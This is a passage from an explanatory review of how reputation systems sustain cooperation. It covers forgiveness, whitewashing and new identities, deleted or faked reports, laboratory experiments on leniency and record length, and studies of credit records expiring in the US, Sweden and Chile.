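If false reports are common, people could also correct them by sometimes giving others the benefit of the doubt. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tests this with two labels and private opinions, comparing people who sometimes think well of someone they should consider bad with people who sometimes help someone they consider bad.

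Assessment generosity, the first of these, makes things worse. In a mixed population with 5% misreadings, followers of L1 consider each other bad 11.6% of the time. If they forgive 5% of bad assessments, this rises to 12.5%, and the share of the time they consider defectors good rises from 7.5% to 13.9%.

This is because nobody else knows about the forgiveness, so it has the same effect as a misreading. If Carla privately forgives Dan and then helps him, others may see her help someone they consider bad. If she refuses to help someone who has just refused Dan, they may consider her refusal unjustified.

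Helping someone with a bad reputation is visible, so it creates fewer disagreements, but it gives defectors help they haven't earned. When norms compete, generous help improves the results only for L7, where the best rate is about 8%. A moderate rate of generous help raises the share of time the population follows L7 from 24.3% to 27.4%, but unconditional defection is still the most common outcome.

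Forgiveness works better when it changes a shared label, as in Murase and Hilbe's models. Everyone then knows that Dan is good again, and nobody blames Carla for helping him.

### What if some acts go unseen?

Labels may also last longer because nobody observes what people do. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, show that this does not change the conditions for cooperation if labels are public and stay the same until someone next observes the person.

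Suppose observers see only half of all acts. A defector is half as likely to get a bad label, but the label lasts twice as long on average. These effects cancel out because a label matters more when it lasts longer, as Glynatsi and colleagues also found. Someone with a wrong label waits twice as long to clear it, but wrong labels are assigned half as often, so the level of cooperation doesn't change either.

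This balance is exact only if people are perfectly patient. If each member gave and received once per period and δ were 0.9, the expected loss from a refusal under Simple Standing would be 0.90b if observers saw every act and 0.82b if they missed half. Members must therefore be somewhat more patient in a community that sees little of what they do.

Cooperation becomes harder if people can't always see each other's labels. In Kim and Murase's second model, donors and observers identify a recipient's label with probability q, and otherwise treat the recipient as unknown. Full cooperation requires people to help unknown recipients, so a defector loses help only when others can see the bad label. The benefit b must therefore be greater than c/q, where c is the cost of helping. If people can identify labels only half the time, the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

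A bad label that fades to "unknown" therefore deters defection less than one that lasts until the person's next observed act. A defector benefits from the fading without doing anything, but can clear the lasting label only by acting well. Kim and Murase find that communities can make up for some of the lost deterrence by harming people with bad labels instead of refusing to help them, although this lowers the punisher's own payoff. When errors are rare, hardly anyone has a bad label, so these harsher punishments cause almost no loss.

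## What happens when people can escape or hide a bad record?

If people can escape a bad record, a punishment can be no worse for them than the easiest way of escaping it. They may be able to come back under a new name, delete a report, or count on their victims not to report them. This limits how long a punishment can usefully last, even when every report is accurate.

### The whitewashing condition

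Whitewashing means shedding a bad record by leaving and rejoining under a new identity. Zhang and colleagues extend their full-reset model to let members do this at the end of each period, after they see their new level. A new identity costs c_w and comes with the newcomer's label.

Members whitewash if the newcomer's label is worth more than their own by over c_w. To prevent this, a scheme needs

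v(newcomer's level) − v(worst level) ≤ c_w

But deterrence requires a gap between good and bad labels. If newcomers start at the top level and members there are supposed to help, the incentive constraint and the whitewashing condition together require

c / [δ(1 − 2ε)] ≤ v(L) − v(0) ≤ c_w

In the standard example, where a favour costs 1 and the error rate is 20%, the left-hand side is 2.3. If a new identity costs less than 2.3, a scheme that starts newcomers at the top can't also get members at the top to help.

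Harsher punishment widens the gap, so it works only where identities are more expensive. The following figures, calculated from the model's formulas, are for schemes from the earlier sections, with newcomers at the top level:

| Scheme | Welfare | Identity cost needed to prevent whitewashing |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule with three levels | 8.50 | 2.8 |
| Best rule with two levels | 7.67 | 8.4 |
| Rule A, L = 1 | 7.38 | 10.0 |
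| Rule A, L = 2 | 6.21 | 15.8 |
| Rule A, L = 3 | 5.37 | 19.1 |

If a new identity costs 12, a community using Rule A can punish for one period but not for two, because defectors facing two periods would pay the 12 and return to the top at once. The best three-level rule does well because it punishes only slightly more than deterrence requires, so defectors have little to gain from a new identity. Zhang and colleagues show that whitewashing is never worthwhile under any rule if a new identity costs at least (b + c)/[1 − δ(1 − ε)], which is 25.9 here.

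### Where should newcomers start?

A community can also narrow the gap by giving newcomers a worse label. If they start at level 0, a new identity is worth no more than the worst old one, so nobody whitewashes even if identities are free. But then every newcomer serves the full punishment without having done anything wrong.

Under Rule A with four levels, the trade-off looks like this:

| Newcomers start at level | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
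|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of members at the top | 60% | 50% | 43% | 37% |
| Welfare | 5.37 | 4.47 | 3.83 | 3.36 |
| Identity cost needed | 19.1 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 0 |

Starting everyone at the bottom reduces welfare by more than a third. With only two levels, it would reduce welfare by 12%, from 7.38 to 6.48, because newcomers would wait only one period for help. So when people can easily get new identities, long punishment has an extra disadvantage because newcomers have to go through it too.

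Zhang and colleagues also let a community with four reputation levels choose its behaviour rule and newcomers' starting level together. Starting newcomers at the top gives the highest welfare, but it prevents whitewashing only if favours are a small burden on the giver. When the burden is larger, the best starting level in their example drops straight to 0 and stays there as long as any cooperation is possible. The starting level can be higher if new identities are more expensive.

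Under the two-sided condition above, a favour that costs 3 needs a gap of at least 6.9 to deter defection, three times the gap needed for a favour that costs 1. If a new identity costs 5, newcomers can start at the top only if favours cost no more than about 2.2.

### Paying dues

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much a community loses when new identities are free, even if it handles them as well as possible, for a prisoner's dilemma in which g and l are both 1. The paper mentions a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group found out and expelled her, she joined others with new stories.

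In their model, a share α of members leaves each period, and the chance of leaving is the only reason members discount the future. Everyone can look up the full history of any name, but new names are free. If people had to keep their names, the community could trust newcomers and defect for one period on anyone who had just broken the rule. Cooperation would then be almost complete. With free names, a cheat would avoid this punishment by coming back as a trusted newcomer.

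The community could instead threaten to stop all cooperation after any defection. That removes the benefit of a new name, but a single mistake or malicious member would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier solution is for established members to sometimes defect on newcomers, who still cooperate with them. Established members defect with probability q, in periods chosen by a shared random signal. Otherwise, everyone in good standing cooperates.

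To find q, consider an established member who defects on another and gains 1. With probability 1 − α they are still around next period, but have to return as a newcomer. In a period when dues are collected, they lose 2 if they meet an established member, because they get −1 instead of 1. If they meet another newcomer, they lose 1, because an established member would have collected dues of their own and got 2. When errors are rare, newcomers make up a share α of the population, so defecting doesn't pay if

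q(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1

If a tenth of members leave each period (α = 0.1), q has to be at least 58%. The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 95% of full cooperation. Over a lifetime, each member loses 1/(2 − α), which is roughly the value of half a period of cooperation, whether the average stay is five periods or fifty. Shorter stays spread that loss over fewer periods, so easily replaced names lower the average payoff most where people come and go quickly.

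Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large community where errors are rare but keep happening, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which established members defect on newcomers. Newcomers must expect lower payoffs than established members, or people would cheat and rejoin as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer payoffs from newcomers to established members. When an established member defects on a newcomer instead of cooperating, the newcomer's payoff falls by 2, but the established member's rises by 1. If newcomers had to start with low-stakes dealings instead, nobody would receive what they gave up.

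A community that collected dues only after a period in which somebody cheated would hardly ever waive them, because with 10,000 members and one error per 1,000 actions, about ten errors happen every period.

### Fees and single-use names

An entry fee makes a new identity expensive without mistreating newcomers. The fee would waste nothing if everyone valued money equally and the community divided the fees among its members. But a fee high enough to deter rich members from taking new identities may keep poor people out.

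Friedman and Resnick give an example of an entry fee where a tenth of members leave each period and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. A rich member who cheats gains 1, which is worth 100 in money to them, and has a 90% chance of still being there to pay the fee again under a new identity. The fee must therefore be about 111 to deter them. A poor member would never join at that price, because the ten periods they can expect to stay are worth only 10 to them, even with full cooperation.

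They prefer to limit each person to one certified pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity, then certifies the pseudonym without seeing it. This uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature and keeps members anonymous. People without a certified pseudonym can still take part, but others defect on them. In equilibrium everyone uses a certified pseudonym, and the community can trust newcomers again.

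Someone still has to decide how widely each name applies. If one name covers a whole family of support groups, a person expelled from one group can't move on to the next, but anyone can connect what a member said in different groups. Some members may have good reason to keep those statements separate.

### When victims keep quiet

Even if people can't change their names, a community that relies on word of mouth needs victims to report defections. Ali and Miller (2016) show in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* that permanent exclusion can give victims a reason not to report them.

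Ana, Boris and Carla meet in pairs. Each pair meets at random times, on average once a month, and nobody else sees when they meet or what they do. At each meeting, both choose an effort a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises their partner's by a + a². If both make the effort, each ends up with a. Someone who shirks while their partner makes the effort gets a + a². People can hide past meetings but can't invent them.

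Suppose they discount the future at a rate of 0.5 per month, so that a partnership worth a per meeting has a future value of 2a. If each pair relied only on its own relationship, a shirker would gain a² and lose 2a, so the highest sustainable effort would be 2. If everyone automatically learned of every offence, a shirker would lose both partners, worth 4a in total, so an effort of 4 would be sustainable.

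Now suppose victims decide what to tell others, the community aims for an effort of 2.5, and anyone caught shirking is permanently excluded. Ana shirks on Boris, who then meets Carla. If he tells her, both lose Ana as a partner forever. Boris and Carla are then deterred from shirking on each other only by the threat of losing their own relationship, so their effort falls to 2. Their relationship is then worth 2 to Boris now and 4 in the future, or 6 in total.

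If he says nothing, Carla still makes an effort of 2.5, and he can shirk on her for a payoff of 8.75. So he keeps quiet and cheats her, for his own gain, not to protect Ana. Ana's exclusion removes one of the people who would have punished him for cheating Carla, and Carla doesn't know it.

The same happens at any effort above 2. Ali and Miller prove that permanent exclusion does no better than separate pairs in a community of any size. A community could also reward people who report offences. In symmetric partnerships, these rewards can't raise either partner's earnings above the most they could earn in a separate pair, but they might let both partners earn that much at once.

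### Why forgiveness makes people talk

If Ana will eventually deal with people again, Boris has more to lose by cheating Carla, because he may still be excluded when Ana returns. This gives him a reason not to cheat, and he can safely tell the truth.

Ali and Miller construct a scheme in which each excluded person returns at a random time. This scheme beats permanent exclusion if r < 2λ(n − 3), where r is the discount rate, λ is how often each pair meets and n is the number of people. With the numbers above, four people are enough. For three people, they use a different scheme, in which the guilty earn forgiveness by working while their partner shirks.

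The return dates have to be independent. If everyone were forgiven on the same day, Boris would be back in time to deal with Ana whether he had cheated or not. Her return would then give him no reason to stay honest, and the scheme would again do no better than separate pairs.

Forgiveness can be slow. In a four-person example where each pair meets once a month on average, Ali and Miller find that the best forgiveness rate is at most about 5% a month, so the average exclusion lasts at least about 20 months. That is enough time for a pair to have met about 20 times.

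This model has no errors, so its case for ending punishment is separate from the one about falsely accused cooperators. It depends on how information travels. If offences were revealed automatically, as with the labels in earlier sections, permanent exclusion would sustain the most cooperation. Permanent exclusion would also work if everyone knew when two people had met, because anyone who refused to show what happened at a meeting would look guilty.

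### Deleting a single report

On a review site, a business may be able to persuade a customer to withdraw a bad review. This is more damaging than whitewashing, because the business keeps all its good reviews.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, study what happens if members see each new entry on their record and can erase it. When records count defections, members can defect, erase the mark and carry on as before. Punishment length then makes no difference, because nobody ever has a mark. They prove that with any first-order record, the only strict equilibrium is for everyone always to defect. (In a strict equilibrium, each person's action is better for them than any alternative.)

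The remaining option is to reward good reports instead of punishing bad ones. Members can delete reports but can't invent them, so a long list of good reports shows that someone has cooperated many times.

Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, shows that cooperation breaks down if members can delete reports and stay long enough. Because they can always delete the latest report, their prospects never get worse. To make them cooperate, the community must therefore improve their prospects each time by enough to make up for what they sacrifice. But there is a limit to how good prospects can get, and members who reach it have no reason to cooperate again.

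This puts a limit on how often anyone cooperates in a lifetime. In the gift-giving game played in both directions, with b = 10 and c = 1, a member's payoff in any period is between −1 and 10. Pei's proof then implies that a member cooperates at most 11δ/(1 − δ) times on average. With β = 0.8, this is never more than 44, however long people stay:

| Average stay, in periods | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
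|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the share of actions that are cooperative | 42% | 4% | 0.4% |

In most models of repeated games, longer lives make cooperation easier because people have more of a future to lose. Here, that effect is too weak to matter once lives are long, because most members already have all the reputation worth having.

The result assumes that records don't reveal how many times a member has dealt with others. A site that also published the number of completed sales would make missing reviews visible, so the proof wouldn't apply to it. The result still holds if deleting a report has a small cost, such as a gift card for the customer.

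### When deletion leaves some cooperation

For shorter lives, the outcome depends on whether a member gives up more by cooperating with a defector (l) or with a cooperator (g). When nobody can edit first-order records, cooperation is easier if g is less than l. Pei finds that deletion reverses this. If g is less than or equal to l, no purifiable equilibrium has any cooperation, however long members live.

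The reason is that members with the best records always defect. To reward them, others have to cooperate with people they know will defect. If g is at most l, anyone willing to do that is at least as willing to cooperate with everybody else. People with poor records are then treated just as well, so a good record brings no advantage.

If g is greater than l, a player gives up less by cooperating with a defector than by cooperating with a cooperator. In Pei's scheme, a community uses this difference by dividing its members into juniors, who have no cooperation on their record, and seniors, who have cooperated at least once and remain seniors for life. Seniors defect on everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors, but only sometimes with each other.

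The juniors' cooperation resembles paying dues, but seniors don't go on to cooperate with each other as Friedman and Resnick's established members do. This is because seniors can delete a bad report without losing anything, whereas members who can change only their name have to give up a good record to escape one.

This arrangement works only if there are enough juniors to make promotion worthwhile. With g = 1, l = 0.5 and β = 0.8, it works if between about 8% and 75% of members leave each period. About a third of actions are cooperative at 50% turnover, but only a tenth are at 10%, because most members are then seniors. Below 8%, seniors meet so few juniors that nobody wants to be promoted, and above 75%, too few members would stay long enough to benefit from promotion.

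### Faking reports

Members may also be able to add reports, for example by inventing deals that went well. Clark and colleagues point out that the community then can't reward good reports, because anyone could produce as many as they liked. It can still count bad reports, as long as members can't remove them.

Fake good reports also rule out most of the ways back into good standing described in earlier sections. Under a full reset, a defector could invent L good reports and return to the top standing without helping anyone. Under GrimK, good conduct never repairs a record, so defectors gain nothing by faking it, but their punishment lasts for life.

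A ban that ends after a fixed time could avoid both problems, since members can't fake the passing of time. The record-keeper would have to date each offence and check that nobody backdates one. It may also need to hide those dates from the people who are supposed to enforce the ban, as with Bhaskar and Thomas's lenders.

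## What do experiments and real record systems show?

Laboratory experiments show that people overlook more defections when they know that mistakes happen. In some experiments, longer records also made strangers more trustworthy. Credit data show how much people gain when a bad record expires, but provide much less evidence on whether the threat of a long record prevents defaults.

### How do fixed partners respond to mistakes?

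In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) paid 384 people at Harvard to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, each pair played again with probability 7/8, so a pairing lasted about eight rounds on average. Each player then moved on to a partner they had never played before.

Cooperating took 2 points from the player and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the session. In most sessions, the computer changed one move in eight to its opposite. Players knew this error rate and learned when the computer had changed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. These were errors of action, since the partner actually lost the points.

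At this error rate, permanent punishment would soon end cooperation, because two players who always mean to cooperate have only a 45% chance of getting through three rounds without an accidental defection.

The experiment measured two kinds of mercy. Leniency is how often players kept cooperating right after their partner's first defection, which corresponds to the tolerance threshold K. Forgiveness is how often players who had started punishing went back to cooperation in the next round, which corresponds to the punishment length T. When a favour was worth four times what it took from the giver, the last four games of each session gave these results:

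| Error rate | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| First defection overlooked | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Return to cooperation, per round of punishment | 19% | 47% | 32% |

If the chance of forgiveness were the same in every round, punishment would last about five rounds when there were no errors, two when the error rate was 1/16, and three when it was 1/8. These figures are rough because some players never forgave and others punished for only a round or two. In a questionnaire afterwards, many players wrote that they had assumed a first defection was an error.

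Players were no more lenient at an error rate of 1/8 than at 1/16, which surprised Fudenberg and colleagues. One possible reason is that more of the defections at the higher rate were deliberate. They estimate that 23% of players always defected at the higher rate, compared with 5% at the lower rate.

Leniency also depended on how much a favour was worth relative to its cost. With one error in eight moves, players overlooked between 63% and 67% of first defections when a favour was worth at least twice its cost. When it was worth only 1.5 times its cost, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and players overlooked far fewer (17% according to the paper's text, 29% according to a table in it). Forgiveness rose at a higher ratio, from 18% when a favour was worth twice its cost to 33% when it was worth 2.5 times.

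A common lenient strategy was to punish only after two defections in a row, which a partner could exploit by alternating between defecting and cooperating. With favours worth 8 and costing 2, and no errors, the alternator would average 7 points a round instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation, while the lenient player would average 2. The Self players in the evolutionary models exploit the neutral label in a similar way. But Fudenberg and colleagues found no significant share of alternators, and lenient strategies were among the most successful in the sessions where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

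Errors can make a lenient strategy more stable. Under one strategy in the experiment, players cooperate until there have been two rounds in a row with a defection, then defect forever. This isn't an equilibrium without errors, because a player could defect once at no risk. Errors make a deliberate defection risky, since an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation permanently. At the highest benefit in the experiment and an error rate of 1/8, that risk is enough to deter deliberate defection.

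Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 and found a significant effect in the same direction, according to the entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's atlas of replications.

### Why strangers may forgive less

Evidence on forgiveness between fixed partners may not apply to strangers. Forgiving a fixed partner may restore that partner's cooperation in the next round, but someone who helps a stranger with a bad record usually gets nothing in return, and under some update rules gets a bad mark too. In a pair, a player who overlooks a deliberate defection is also the one who suffers for it, whereas in a community the next victim is probably someone else.

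Fixed partners also have better information because they know how they treated each other in every earlier round. A player can often tell whether a partner's defection was a response to one of their own. A stranger has to rely on the record, and first-order records don't show whether a defection was a response to an earlier one.

*Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers* (Duffy, Xie and Lee, 2011) describes an earlier experiment in which John Duffy and Jack Ochs compared fixed pairs with randomly changing partners. As players gained experience, those in fixed pairs learned to cooperate, while those with changing partners learned to defect, even when they had some information about their partners' past actions.

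### Coloured labels and raw histories

Strangers cooperate more when labels identify whom to punish. In *An experimental test of the efficacy of a simple reputation mechanism*, Stahl (2013) tested a version of Kandori's scheme in which each player was labelled green or purple. A green player who defected on another green player turned purple, but one who defected on a purple player stayed green. Cooperation rose steadily as players gained experience with these labels, but fell steadily when there were no labels.

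Stahl's experiment supports the claim that labels can deter defection among strangers. Stahl didn't compare punishments of different lengths, so the experiment doesn't help a designer choose a length.

A record of past actions may be less effective than a label. *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) reports an experiment in which 192 students at Osaka University played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with partners changing at random each round. After each round, the game continued with probability 14/15, so games lasted about 15 rounds on average. A third of the students saw no record, a third saw their partner's last five actions, and a third also saw what the partner's own partners had done in those rounds.

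Students cooperated 52% of the time without a record, 51% when they saw their partner's actions and 59% when they saw both sets of actions. None of the differences was statistically significant. Kamei and colleagues still estimate that 36% of those who saw only their partner's actions and 58% of those who saw both sets based their decisions on this information.

They blame the result on students who always defected, who made up 16% to 22% of each condition. This is the bad-apples problem that Sugaya and Wolitzky identified. These students probably don't explain the whole result, because a record should make them easier to single out.

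Another possible explanation is that the groups were too small for records to add much. Most students without a record played tit for tat, treating their next partner as the last one had treated them. In a group of four, those two partners are the same person one time in three, so tit for tat rewarded or punished the right person that often. The theory also allows full cooperation in this game with or without a record, so it didn't predict that records would help.

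Stahl's players may have done better because a colour separated justified from unjustified defections. Players who see a list of actions have to work this out themselves. Even the fuller record in Osaka didn't show whether the people a partner had defected against deserved it. But the two experiments differed in other ways, so a direct comparison would need to test both kinds of record on the same kind of group.

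Camera and Casari studied strangers in repeated games and found that some ways of monitoring and punishing people raised cooperation significantly. Their players mostly punished selectively. Kamei and colleagues point out that when monitoring also reveals who people are, the improvement may come from knowing their identities.

### Does a longer record deter more?

Duffy and colleagues tested record length more directly, using accurate records and a game that resembles lending. An investor starts with 35 points and can keep them or hand them to a trustee. The trustee can then return part of the proceeds, which leaves the investor with 45 points and the trustee with 55, or keep everything, which leaves the investor with nothing and the trustee with 100.

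In the main sessions, 84 students played in groups of six, with random partners each period and a probability of 0.8 that the game would continue. The trustee's record was hidden, limited to their last action, or complete. A complete record gave the share of investments that the trustee had repaid in the current game, along with up to ten recent actions. Each group played under two or three of these conditions in turn. In their last condition, some groups had to pay 2 points to see a complete record.

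A short record might not deter cheating because the punishment can be smaller than the gain. A trustee who keeps everything gains 45 points. If investors refuse to trust them for only the next period, the trustee loses 55 points in that period, which is worth 0.8 × 55 = 44 today, one point less than the gain. Exclusion for the rest of the game would lower the trustee's payoff by 220. Duffy and colleagues add that a record of only the last action lets a cheat restore their reputation with a single good act.

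The table shows the share of meetings in which the investor invested and the trustee repaid:

| Order of conditions | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record, last action | 30% | 61% | |
| Last action, no record | 35% | 38% | |
| No record, complete record, complete record for a fee | 43% | 79% | 80% |
| Complete record, no record, complete record for a fee | 77% | 26% | 50% |

Among groups that began with a record, those that saw the complete record did more than twice as well as those that saw only the last action. But when groups had first played without any record, the difference between 61% and 79% wasn't significant. Each row covers only three or four groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, Duffy and colleagues note that Claudia Keser's earlier experiment also found that longer rating histories raised trust more than shorter ones.

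These results support the deterrence side of the trade-off, but they don't test recovery from errors, because no trustee got a bad record by mistake. A complete record would have looked less attractive if one in ten honest repayments had been recorded as a default.

When investors had to pay for records, they bought them only 24% of the time, less than half as often as the equilibrium predicted. Trustees still repaid 88% of investments. They didn't know whether a particular investor had checked, and the possibility seems to have been enough to make most of them repay. A record can therefore deter cheating even if investors rarely check it, although one of the six groups repaid only 63% of investments.

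In the sessions without records, defection also spread less than in the contagion models, which assume that people always pass it on. Investors who had met a defection and hadn't started one themselves still invested 42% of the time, and trustees in the same position repaid 67% of investments.

The threat of contagion probably wasn't what kept these players cooperating either. In four other groups, players knew that each game would end after exactly five periods, which in theory removes the threat. They still invested and repaid in 38% of meetings, which was not significantly different from the rate in the groups with no fixed end.

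### When one bad rating counts for less

*Less sensitive reputation spurs cooperation* (Greiff and Paetzel, 2016) comes closest of these experiments to testing record length with unreliable reports. Over 15 periods with changing partners, 180 students in Hamburg each chose how many of three units to contribute to a shared pot. Each unit lowered the contributor's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 3. Partners then rated each other from 0 to 10 stars. Half of the students saw their partner's most recent rating, and the other half saw the average of the last three.

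Suppose Ana's ratings are all 10 except for a single 0. If people see only her latest rating, her score falls to 0 for one period. If they see the average of her latest three, it falls to 6.7 for three periods. Averaging spreads the same total loss over more periods, which made no difference to the best outcome for Dellarocas's seller.

In the experiment, however, students contributed about 50% more when they saw averages (1.43 units instead of 0.94). Ratings were subjective and didn't always match contributions, so an average was a more reliable guide than a single rating. Students reacted about twice as strongly to each star of an average as to each star of a single rating.

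As a result, a bad rating probably led to a bigger total punishment under averages, even though it did less damage in any one period. According to Greiff and Paetzel's regressions, partners contributed 0.071 units less for each star missing from a latest rating and 0.138 units less for each star missing from an average. We can use these figures to estimate what Ana loses when her rating drops from 10 to 0:

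| Record shown | Latest rating | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in partner's contribution, per period | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Periods affected | 1 | 3 |
| Ana's total loss in points | 2.1 | 4.1 |

Contributing nothing instead of three units saves Ana 3 points. If her rating fell by ten stars, the expected loss would be too small to deter her under the latest rating but large enough under the average. This estimate treats the regression results as cause and effect and ignores the end of the game, so it shows only how the incentive could have changed. The trade-off is that an undeserved zero would also have hurt Ana more in total under averages, although students as a group did better under them.

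The two conditions are hard to compare because the data for the latest-rating condition came from an earlier experiment, and students in the averages condition already contributed more in the first period, before anyone had a rating. Greiff and Paetzel think these students expected the averages to be more reliable, but the two groups may simply have been different. The experiment also changed both how long a bad rating lasted and how far it lowered the score, so it can't separate their effects.

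The published version, *Information about average evaluations spurs cooperation* (Greiff and Paetzel, 2020), adds that how ratings are summarised matters even when people can also see the individual ratings. A site that publishes every rating therefore still has to decide which summary to put at the top.

### What happens when a credit record expires?

Most industrialised countries limit how long a credit bureau can report a default. This is similar to plain exclusion, but lenders can charge more or lend less instead of refusing, and many other details in the file help them judge a borrower.

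Researchers can use expiry dates to measure two different effects. The clearing effect is what happens to defaulters once their record is clean. The deterrent effect is how the length of the record changes people's behaviour before they default. Following the same defaulters before and after expiry shows only the clearing effect, so measuring deterrence requires comparing borrowers who expect records of different lengths.

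In the United States, credit bureaus must remove personal bankruptcies after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, found that people's credit scores then jumped and they got more bank cards with higher total limits. The more creditworthy bankrupts gained the most. People with low credit ratings also gained, but their average limit was still low, rising from about $215 to $600.

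In the longer term, these borrowers had lower scores and missed more payments than predicted by their original scores, which took the bankruptcy into account. So the old bankruptcy, unlike a bad label in a community of cooperators, still helped lenders predict who would repay, and clearing it removed that information.

Musto's result measures the clearing effect and shows that a bankruptcy record still restricted people's credit in its tenth year. The tenth year couldn't deter anyone otherwise, but the result doesn't show that people went bankrupt less often because the record lasted that long.

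American credit bureaus remove a Chapter 13 bankruptcy after seven years and a Chapter 7 bankruptcy after ten. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* uses this difference to compare Chapter 13 filers around the seven-year mark with Chapter 7 filers whose record is still in place. Removal led to large increases in credit limits and borrowing, but had no effect on employment or earnings.

People choose between these kinds of bankruptcy for many reasons, so the difference between seven and ten years doesn't measure deterrence either. The comparison does measure the effect of clearing a record, because the two groups' finances were moving in parallel before the removal.

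### When employers read the record too

In Sweden, keeping past defaults on file longer also lowered people's earnings. Bos, Breza and Liberman, in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, studied people at the margins of the credit and job markets after the retention period changed. An extra year of bad information reduced their wage earnings by $1,000 and their credit by only a quarter as much.

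*The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* (Bos and Liberman) found that people whose records cleared earlier were more likely to have a job and less likely to be self-employed. The law set a punishment length for borrowing, but this group lost more in wages than in credit. A designer who counted only the lost credit would underestimate how severe each extra year was.

Bos and Liberman suggest that the risk of losing work may give borrowers another reason to repay, but warn that it may also make things worse for vulnerable households that have already had a financial shock. The lost earnings were measured, but the extra deterrence is only a possibility.

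It isn't clear why the American study found no effect on work. According to *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, an old bankruptcy predicts bad credit outcomes but not how people do in the job market, so American employers would have little reason to care about it. The Swedish studies cover a more marginal group and ordinary defaults instead of bankruptcies, which may also explain part of the difference.

### Who pays for a clean slate?

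When a credit bureau deletes a default, lenders can no longer tell the defaulter apart from similar people who have always repaid. Suppose 80 borrowers with clean records each have a 5% chance of defaulting, and 20 with past defaults each have a 25% chance. If lenders can't see the records, they have to judge all 100 by the average risk, which is 9%. This makes the past defaulters look much safer than they are and the other 80 almost twice as risky.

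In February 2012, Chile's Congress ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting the defaults of anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) at the end of 2011. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues report in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* that the order covered 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. They used machine learning to calculate how lenders' predictions would change without the deleted records.

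Clearing records lowered predicted default rates for people who had defaulted and raised them for people who hadn't. Both changes were largest among poorer borrowers. Clearing records can therefore hurt innocent people, and so can long punishment.

Chile's deletion was closer to an amnesty than to a shorter punishment. It applied to defaults that predated the law, so it can show how lenders' information changed but not how people behave when they know in advance that a default will expire sooner. Borrowers may have come to expect another amnesty, which would weaken deterrence, but the change in predictions doesn't measure that.

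### Do shorter records lead to more defaults?

Sweden provides the best evidence on this question. Its main credit bureau used to delete missed payments at the end of the third calendar year after they happened, so a missed payment from January stayed on record for almost four years and one from December for just over three. In October 2003, the bureau began deleting each entry exactly three years after the missed payment, which cut the average time on record from three and a half years to three.

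Bos and Nakamura (2014), in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, found that banks tightened their lending standards when defaults stayed on record for less time. Borrowers with the shorter records defaulted more often, but they had more access to credit overall, and the total number of defaults didn't increase. Bos and Nakamura therefore couldn't rule out that the shorter period was better.

The higher default rate fits the theory that shorter punishment weakens deterrence, but it doesn't isolate that effect. People whose records clear sooner can borrow sooner, which gives them more opportunities to default. Banks also changed their standards at the same time.

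An earlier version of the same research, *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (2012), also found that longer records reduced default. But it found that they increased access to credit, while the 2014 version found more access with shorter records. The effect on default is therefore more dependable than the effect on access.

The earlier version also found that fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of getting a clean record, under either rule. Most of them may have been unlucky rather than especially risky, in which case the bureau could clear their records sooner without misleading lenders much. Or the clean record itself may have improved their behaviour by giving them something to lose, as it does for the borrowers in Bhaskar and Thomas's model.
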